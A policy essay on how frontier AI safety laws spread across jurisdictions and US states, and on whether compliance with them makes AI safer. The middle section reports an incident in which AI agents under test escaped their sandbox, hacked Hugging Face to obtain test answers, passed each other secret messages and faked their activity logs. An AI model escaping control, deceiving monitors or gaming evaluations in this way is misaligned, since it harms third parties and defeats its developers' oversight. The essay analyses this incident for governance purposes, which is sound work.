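*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on other countries. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, ranging from Britain and Japan to Kenya and Peru. None of the twenty is home to a company that has trained a model above California's compute threshold, so all of them have to govern frontier models built by companies based elsewhere.

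In June and July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions about general-purpose AI. They looked for prohibitions and for duties to assess severe risks, to test models or check claims about them, and to report serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

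The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 22% are binding law. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions. Much of the binding law applies to someone other than the developer. Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in its laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the company that supplies a general-purpose model.

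Excluding the EU and its members France and Germany leaves seventeen jurisdictions. Of these, only South Korea legally requires developers of such models to assess the models' risks. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether South Korea also requires testing. They state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of South Korea's act as one. None of the seventeen legally requires developers to report serious incidents.

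The AI Act classifies AI in two ways, by high-risk uses such as hiring and by the capabilities of general-purpose models. Legislators elsewhere have mostly borrowed the first classification, and none has adopted the EU's general-purpose class by name. Most jurisdictions that define such AI use a written description or the kind of content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a measurable property of the model, such as training compute. The EU has therefore had more influence on how other countries regulate high-risk uses than on how they regulate general-purpose models, including any that could help someone build a weapon.

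Governments have been much quicker to set up bodies that test AI. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have one, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit and can't require the companies to change them.

The mapping covers what legal texts require, not what companies do. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's lack of binding law may matter less than it seems. Similar texts also don't show which government copied the other. The researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete than they might under a neutral scheme.

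### The countries usually cited as imitators

Before the developments of 2026, CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, had already found that few countries were copying the EU's AI Act. It named Peru, which had passed two similar laws, and Canada and Brazil, which were drafting their own. CEPA gave several reasons other countries held back. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way that even EU lawyers find hard to follow. It also makes companies pay for assessments before they can sell their products, while many governments expect AI to do more good than harm.

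More recent examples of copying are weaker. In Peru, Schwab and colleagues found a criminal statute with prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, but no definition of such AI and no duty to assess or test it. Peru may have copied the EU's general approach to risk, but not its rules for frontier models.

Canada still has no general AI law. A Canadian expert interviewed for the mapping didn't expect one, because the government's priority is to commercialise AI. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code has little influence, since the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

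Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill with EU-style risk categories in December 2024. In June 2026 the president of the lower house promised a vote that same month, according to Correio Braziliense's *Câmara vai votar projeto que restringe poder das big techs* (2026). On November 5 the bill still had no committee opinion or vote date, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright*. If the lower house changes the text, the bill goes back to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if it were published in January 2027, most of it would not apply until 2029.

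Brazil's bill also copies the AI Act only in part. It would make AI developers pay for the copyrighted works they use, whereas the AI Act requires them to have a copyright policy. Brazil's existing binding rules on AI concern courts, elections and crime.

Attempts to copy the EU's AI Act can fail, as in Chile. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the Chilean government had modelled its revised bill closely on the Act, and that companies, academics and civil society groups opposed the bill at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria that would also place demanding duties on developers haven't passed.

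Switzerland may have no AI law partly because the EU has one. Expert reviewers attributed the gap to Swiss reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. If they are right, market spillover can make legislative spillover less likely, because a government has less reason to pass its own rules if it expects developers to follow the EU's anyway. The country's protection would then depend on developers continuing to follow the EU's rules.

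#### South Korea

South Korea is the strongest case of a country adopting something like the EU's frontier rules. Its AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on January 22, 2026. The act sets safety duties for "high-performance" AI and requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country. Cho (2026) reports in *Could you be fined for AI content?* that officials expect the representative requirement to apply to only a handful of firms, such as Google and OpenAI.

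South Korea's safety duties are narrow. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two other conditions, one on whether it is state of the art and one on the severity of its risks. When the act took effect, the government believed no model in the world met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. By the estimates CSIS used, at least three models had already passed 10²⁶, so either the other conditions excluded them or the government estimated their compute differently.

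Enforcement is also weak. The government promised not to investigate or penalise anyone for at least a year. After that, it can fine a company only for ignoring a corrective order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), while California can fine a developer fifty times as much for one violation.

South Korea's act may owe as much to international discussion as to the EU. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) suggests that the country's politicians became keen on AI safety after hosting the 2024 Seoul summit. A deputy minister said the government was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". The act's compute threshold matches the American figure, not the European one. South Korea seems to have partly followed several regulatory models, and so far its act has put no safety duty on any known frontier AI system.

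*프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reported in November that Australia was preparing legislation to require risk assessments and incident reports, after the EU and several American states had done so. Australia's current binding rules on general-purpose AI apply only to particular sectors.

### From California to New York and Illinois

Copying is much easier to trace among the American states. New York's legislature passed its original RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. But New York's current version uses most of California's wording, including its thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk.

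New York made some of the parts it copied from California stricter. It shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, raised the maximum fine for repeat violations, and gave an office the power to write further rules. But it left out the whistleblower protections. Illinois kept New York's deadline and fines and put the whistleblower protections back in.

Illinois's biggest addition was the yearly independent audit. Developers must send the full audit report to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and publish a redacted summary, according to National Law Review. The first version of New York's bill also required third-party evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition, CSIS reports. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both states now ask developers only to disclose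 whether they used outside evaluators.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated on purpose, with each state adding a layer. The shared definitions fit that description, but they would also match if each state had simply started from the previous one's text.

Companies and their allies had resisted the first two laws, but Illinois's bill, which was stricter than either, passed with bipartisan votes and support from both safety advocates and industry. A likely reason is that the second and third laws cost companies much less than the first. A developer that has written a framework for California can use nearly the same document in Illinois, so it pays mainly to meet the requirements Illinois added.

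OpenAI calls its preferred version of this process "reverse federalism". Normally Congress sets a national rule and the states work within it. Under reverse federalism, several large states pass matching laws first, and their shared rules serve as a national standard until Congress adopts one. This suits a company that would rather have one set of duties than fifty. It also gives the company a reason to support close copies of a law it once opposed, but not a law that a state designs from scratch.

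These states' three laws mostly apply to the same few companies, so a fourth identical law would cover little additional risk. Copying helps because later states add stricter duties and because several laws are harder to repeal than one.

### The campaign against state laws

The security that extra laws provide depends on what threatens them. Suppose each of the three states has a 30% chance of repealing its law. If they decide independently, the chance that all three repeal their laws is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. But a single act of Congress could override all three. If the chance of that is 30%, having three laws is hardly safer against that threat than having one.

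In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large package of President Trump's priorities, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. Trump's executive order of December 11 can't repeal a state's law, so it relies on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas, among others, to narrow or roll back their laws. It offers no evidence of what those states would have done otherwise, so the order's effect may be smaller than the Center suggests. The order didn't stop the frontier laws. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois followed in July.

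The difference may be who has to comply. According to National Law Review, Colorado's act covered developers and users of AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or insurance. Thousands of ordinary businesses might make such decisions, and many would have had a reason to complain. The frontier laws affect a handful of companies that already did most of what the laws require. Colorado's act is also closer to the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, the part of that Act other countries have been most willing to copy, and it is among the American laws under the most pressure.

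### What Congress may take from the states

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes it as an attempt to make the three states' system federal. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, would license independent organisations to audit large developers.

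In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to National Law Review, it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of critical incidents within 24 hours, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set a uniform national standard, so companies wouldn't face different rules in each state.

A federal law like this would meet the sceptics' main condition, because it would come from the national government of the country where the leading developers are based. It would cover developers based outside California, and Congress could back it with powers that no state has, such as export controls. The states would already have tested the text and gained some experience of using it.

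If federal preemption sets a ceiling, no state can require more than the national standard, and a weak national law would replace Illinois's audits with weaker requirements. If it sets a floor, it overrides only weaker state laws, and a state can still try stricter duties that others may copy later.

Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act as a minimum standard that would override only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by December 1, but Trahan may go ahead without him now that Democrats have won both houses.

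#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that borrows language from California's laws. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models.

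Unlike the state laws, the draft would let the government stop a model. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, a shorter list than California's. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

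Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress could thus adopt California's language while canceling part of California's law. This might be a good exchange for safety, since a federal court would be able to halt a model, which the states cannot do. The exchange would be worse if courts rarely used that power and the states could no longer tighten their rules.

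### Copying or a common source

Similar laws don't prove that one caused another, because lawmakers may all have drawn on the same earlier work. CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments leading companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a transparency proposal Anthropic published while states were debating their bills. All nine contain the same four duties: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them.

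Two of those nine documents are voluntary commitments or proposals from the companies. The Seoul commitments also came more than a year before SB 53, and several developers had safety frameworks before that. New York could therefore have written a similar law without California's. CSIS also traces the high American compute thresholds to an older source, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked.

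The frameworks differ more on matters where companies had less reason to agree, such as which businesses, models and risks they cover. The EU counts environmental damage and disruption to infrastructure as serious harms, while the American bills define catastrophe by casualties and economic damage.

Duties that companies weren't already offering are therefore better evidence that one legislature influenced another. The independent audit is the most useful example. Proposals for outside checks failed in New York and California in 2025. Illinois then enacted them, a pending bill in Michigan includes them, and both the Obernolte–Trahan bill and Anthropic's draft have a version. But even here the order of events doesn't clearly show who influenced whom, because the Great American AI Act included audits a month before Illinois's governor signed SB 315.

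The history of the audit also suggests that a bill can influence other legislatures without becoming law. The later state bills that CSIS examined did not include SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. In July 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require that ability and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. They may have taken the idea from SB 1047 or reached it independently.

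The common source matters a lot in deciding how much credit one law deserves. If New York would have passed 80% of the same duties anyway, California's law accounts for at most the remaining fifth of what New York's law achieves. Nobody can measure that share. The near-identical wording suggests that SB 53 made the later laws quicker to draft and easier for companies to accept, but the main ideas were circulating before any state enacted them.

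### Copied flaws

Shortly before the AI Act became law, Almada and Radu (2024) argued in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that governments that copied the Act would also copy its mistakes. They thought other countries probably would follow it, and worried about the consequences for fundamental rights.

Their objection starts from the EU's lack of a general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The EU therefore based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law, which treat risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Those methods work fairly well for faulty machines but badly for harms to rights that nobody can express as a number, or that build up from many individually minor acts.

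A country that copies the Act also leaves companies and private standards bodies to decide much of what its requirements mean, even if the country's own constitution would have let it protect rights directly. Almada and Radu add that widespread copying could make the Act's flaws harder to correct later, for example through a treaty. They saw this happening in the negotiations over the Council of Europe's convention on AI, where the EU was pushing for a text similar to the Act.

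Few countries have copied the Act, so this damage has been limited. The argument applies better to the American states, which have copied one another closely. New York and Illinois, for example, followed California in letting each developer decide how demanding its framework would be.

Some gaps appear even in laws that weren't copied from each other. Schwab and colleagues cite research that compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If the same fault caused minor trouble at five companies, regulators might miss the pattern. Neither law requires developers to report near misses, either. The mapping found the same gaps in the other jurisdictions' rules.

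Such gaps are easiest to fix while governments can still try different rules. Illinois could add a duty to report near misses, and California could copy it if the reports proved useful. A federal ceiling with the present wording would prevent that, and every state would have to wait for Congress to correct the mistake.

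## Whether compliance makes AI systems safer

Copying a law spreads its benefits only if complying with it makes AI systems safer. This effect is R in the product at the start, the proportion by which the full change in conduct would cut the risk. R is hard to estimate because the catastrophes these laws target haven't happened. Less serious accidents have happened, including one at OpenAI about six months after California's law took effect.

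### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access.

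OpenAI says the models reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. They broke in, partly with stolen credentials, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the attack, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, an investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on their own, discovered a board where they left each other secret messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

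The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The act's definition of a critical safety incident, which AGORA reproduces, has four parts.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
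| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

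On the last part, the law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED says this covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. If the agents faked their logs to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, the remaining question is whether this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The official spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the logs. But the office has since told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The developer also makes the first judgement, because it decides whether to file a report.

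A wider definition of a reportable incident might have helped. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. If that activity had been reportable, the 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report it to the state by mid-June, weeks before the attack. The office would still have had to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to act, since SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test.

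One accident can't settle how much SB 53 reduces risk, because a law could prevent half of all such accidents and still not prevent this one. SB 53 does require a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight, but OpenAI's agents still got around its oversight more than once. By late September, the company had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). It was using about 7,000 graphics processors to search its training and evaluation records for more such activity.

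#### OpenAI's request and California's response

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains that developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would have met this definition, but a model's attempt to sabotage OpenAI's own safety research might not.

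California's legislature had only ten days left in its session and doesn't appear to have amended SB 53. It passed two bills on outside checks, and Governor Newsom signed both, according to Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

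On November 18 Newsom published recommendations that go well beyond OpenAI's request. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during and after training. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Until legislators adopt something like these proposals, the state's reading of SB 53 implies that a developer could have an identical accident and not have to report it.

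### What the frameworks promise

Better reporting would mainly help regulators learn about accidents. To prevent them, SB 53 relies on each large developer to write a safety framework and follow it. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill called this "a light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". The safety this approach provides depends largely on what developers choose to promise.

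*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best existing score on each criterion would reach 54%, so most developers could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

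All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure severity. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers not yet identified. A developer could fully comply with a framework like this without having to decide how likely a disaster must be before it withholds a model.

The scores compare what companies wrote with a deliberately demanding standard. A company that publishes little would score badly even if it were careful, and a careless company could score well by promising things it doesn't do. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework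 of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

### How developers revise them

Developers can also change their promises, and Zhu studied how clearly they tell the public about the changes. Only seven of the twelve companies in his collection had at least two labelled versions. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and marked a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company or what would trigger it. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

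Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes.

| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not what changed | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

On Zhu's strict measure, which combines the last two rows, companies failed to fully identify 64% of the changes. On his lenient measure, which counts only the last row, the figure is 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

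Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In their accounts of the changes, companies omitted or incompletely described 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as changes, the share falls to slightly less than half. Companies may therefore be adding commitments to their frameworks while weakening existing ones.

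Google DeepMind's framework shows how a commitment can loosen. It once set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The revised version keeps the word "substantially" but drops the figure, though the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu doesn't show that any law caused this. But penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vaguely, because it is much harder for the Attorney General to prove that a company misjudged "substantially" than that it missed a number.

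#### How far to trust the numbers

The biggest limitation of Zhu's study is that no other person coded the data independently. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help with the first round of coding and to do the reliability checks, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. He wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements himself. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items, their codes mostly matched his on which changes were material and whether these weakened a commitment, but matched much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Their strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

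The strict rate also falls from 64% to 49% if he counts sections of a framework instead of single commitments. He has no comparison with other industries, where companies may revise their safety policies just as quietly. The broad finding that companies leave many of their changes unexplained seems fairly reliable, but the exact percentages are much less so.

Zhu's data allow a rough test of SB 53's duty to justify material changes to a framework. Companies failed to fully identify 60% of material changes before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. The increase means little because the data cover only three revisions before and five after, but there is no sign that the duty made revisions clearer. A company can explain why its framework changed without listing what changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, which they could do by publishing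 a marked-up copy. Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### When a promise becomes inconvenient

As the first section noted, a legal duty may have most of its effect when a developer wants to drop a voluntary practice. Anthropic dropped one in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

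Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up copy of this revision, its largest. It explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made on its own, but Zhu found that it didn't mention 27 of the 86 material changes. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

SB 53 couldn't have preserved the pledge, because a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes a justification. The law may not have applied to the pledge at all, since Anthropic complies through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A company can therefore keep ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put only those it is confident it can keep in the document the state enforces. Anthropic did move its commitments on security audits into the compliance document, which may have made them easier to enforce, although Zhu groups relocated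 commitments with weakened ones.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, KQED reports. The law has so far done little to hold companies to such promises when they become hard to keep.

#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also keep its promise while disputing what the promise requires. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) presents both sides' arguments.

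According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards for any model with that rating, to prevent it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI hadn't applied them. The company replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect ones.

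The complaint shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that the company itself wrote. OpenAI also interpreted the rule and chose the tests that decided whether it applied. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification only if the explanation in the safety report changed the framework rather than just explaining it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced a decision since.

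### Evidence that the law has some force

Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, a company that broke its framework risked only bad publicity. Now the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company breaks its framework or makes materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI answered the Midas Project's complaint by saying it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws", so it at least accepted that its framework had legal force.

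ARI, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Once such an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who notices a flaw in a sandbox but has no safety duties may have to rely on California's general whistleblower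 law.

Confidentiality makes it hard to tell whether developers file required reports. They must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. OpenAI could therefore have filed two summaries before the Hugging Face hack, but the public can't find out whether it did or whether either mentioned weak sandboxes. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even the copies legislators receive may omit what companies call trade secrets. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

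#### Investigations and the lawsuit

Regulators responded to the hack more forcefully than SB 53 required. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* adds that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI developers and that attorneys general from 15 states were also seeking information from OpenAI.

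On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents he mentions as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, so the order would matter far more than the money. The order could force a developer to adopt a specific safeguard, which SB 53 can't do.

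But public nuisance and unfair competition are general claims that the state can bring against any business. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions no claim under SB 53. The case is therefore better evidence for the power of a home jurisdiction than for the value of its AI law. SB 53 may still have helped indirectly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and a law that requires companies to publish such promises gives him more of them to compare with their conduct.

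It is too early to know whether the European Commission's requests for information have changed any developer's safeguards. The EU has an advantage over outside researchers because signatories to its Code of Practice must send the AI Office every framework update, with a changelog, within five business days. Zhu notes that the office could use these updates to measure how much each company leaves out.

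### What the law added to the training pauses

OpenAI's most disruptive safety measures in 2026 were pauses. In July it paused work on an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

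No law ordered these pauses, and they came before Bonta's formal investigation. The simplest explanation is that the accidents alarmed OpenAI. But SB 53 obliges a developer to follow its framework, so continuing with a model that needed stronger safeguards could have risked a penalty. OpenAI's lawyers may also have expected a lawsuit. An accident alarms a company's engineers and raises its legal risk at the same time, so outsiders can't tell from the timing which led to a pause.

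The law could have more effect at companies that wouldn't pause voluntarily. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web argued that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so by choice. If that is right, a study of OpenAI alone would miss much of the effect a law could have.

#### A study that could separate the two

Researchers could compare different promises made by the same company. The usual comparison, between companies that a law covers and similar ones that it doesn't, won't work well here because California's law applies to the leading American developers and they all learned of the Hugging Face hack at about the same time.

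Suppose a regulator picks half of each developer's commitments at random, tells the developer which ones, and has auditors check them closely for a year. Independent reviewers measure how many commitments in each half the developer keeps, both before and after that year. An accident should affect the two halves about equally, because chance decided which commitments went into which half. Legal enforcement falls mainly on the audited half. The effect of enforcement is then

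(A₁ − A₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

where A is the share of audited commitments that developers keep, U is the share of the others, and 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the year. If A rises from 60% to 85% and U from 60% to 75%, accidents and everything else that affects both halves account for 15 percentage points, and enforcement adds 10.

The framework versions that Zhu traced contained between 17 and 73 commitments each, so even a dozen developers would provide several hundred. The estimate would be too high if companies neglected the commitments nobody was auditing, and too low if the audits made them more careful about everything. It would also measure only the effect of auditing commitments, not whether a law led companies to make better ones.

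Researchers would then have to find out whether keeping the promises prevents accidents. The number of incidents companies report is a poor measure, because a good reporting law can increase it while the real number falls. Suppose agents escape 100 times a year and companies report 20% of the escapes. If a law cuts escapes to 75 and doubles the reporting rate to 40%, reports rise from 20 to 30.

Incidents that victims themselves detect, as Hugging Face did, would be a better measure if researchers account for victims getting better at noticing attacks. Outside testers could also try the same escape methods on every developer's sandboxes each year. Illinois could include the first part of such a study in its yearly audits, because the auditors will see documents that researchers can't get.

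## How government concern about catastrophic risk becomes law, or fails to

A law that forced developers to secure their tests would do more than SB 53, but governments have often warned that AI could cause a catastrophe and then not passed laws to prevent one. In November 2023, the United States, China and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in Britain. Three years later, neither Britain nor the US Congress had passed a law on frontier models.

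### Policy windows

In a well-known 1984 account of how problems become laws, the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that mostly flow separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see something as a problem they should deal with, often because of a disaster. In the proposal stream, specialists in universities, agencies and think tanks draft solutions, sometimes years before anyone asks for them. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and public opinion change what politicians are willing to vote for.

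A law becomes likely when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window, but somebody still has to connect them. For example, a senator might present an old bill as the answer to whatever has just caused alarm. Windows close when people feel they have dealt with the problem (even if they haven't), when an attempt to act fails, when the crisis drops out of the news, when sympathetic officials leave, or when nobody has a workable proposal.

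Some people who work on AI risk use the related idea of a "risk awareness moment", after which the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The relevant people might be a few executives for an agreement between laboratories, or senior officials and much of the public for strict national regulation.

A risk awareness moment depends only on how worried people are, whereas Kingdon's window also requires a proposal and the votes to pass it. The worry can build gradually, from books and films as well as from accidents. It may also lead to nothing, because the measures take too long to set up, governments don't trust each other to keep an agreement, or people who now believe that AI is powerful decide that they want its benefits more. A modest law doesn't need such a moment, since a governor can sign a bill about safety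 reports without being very afraid of AI.

### The window of 2023 and 2024

#### Britain's summit and its missing bill

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how concern about catastrophic risk reached the top of the British government within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2023 the government said it would be premature to regulate the models behind products like ChatGPT. In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed existential risk with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June he announced an international AI safety summit, held that November at Bletchley Park. Some members of his party objected to inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less.

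*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a sense of crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. The change was mostly in diplomacy and testing. Sunak said companies shouldn't mark their own homework, but he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand. He accepted there was a problem but had no bill he was willing to put to Parliament.

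Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2023 nine companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release, and the government's modest bill would have made those agreements legally binding, according to Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. The technology secretary said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year.

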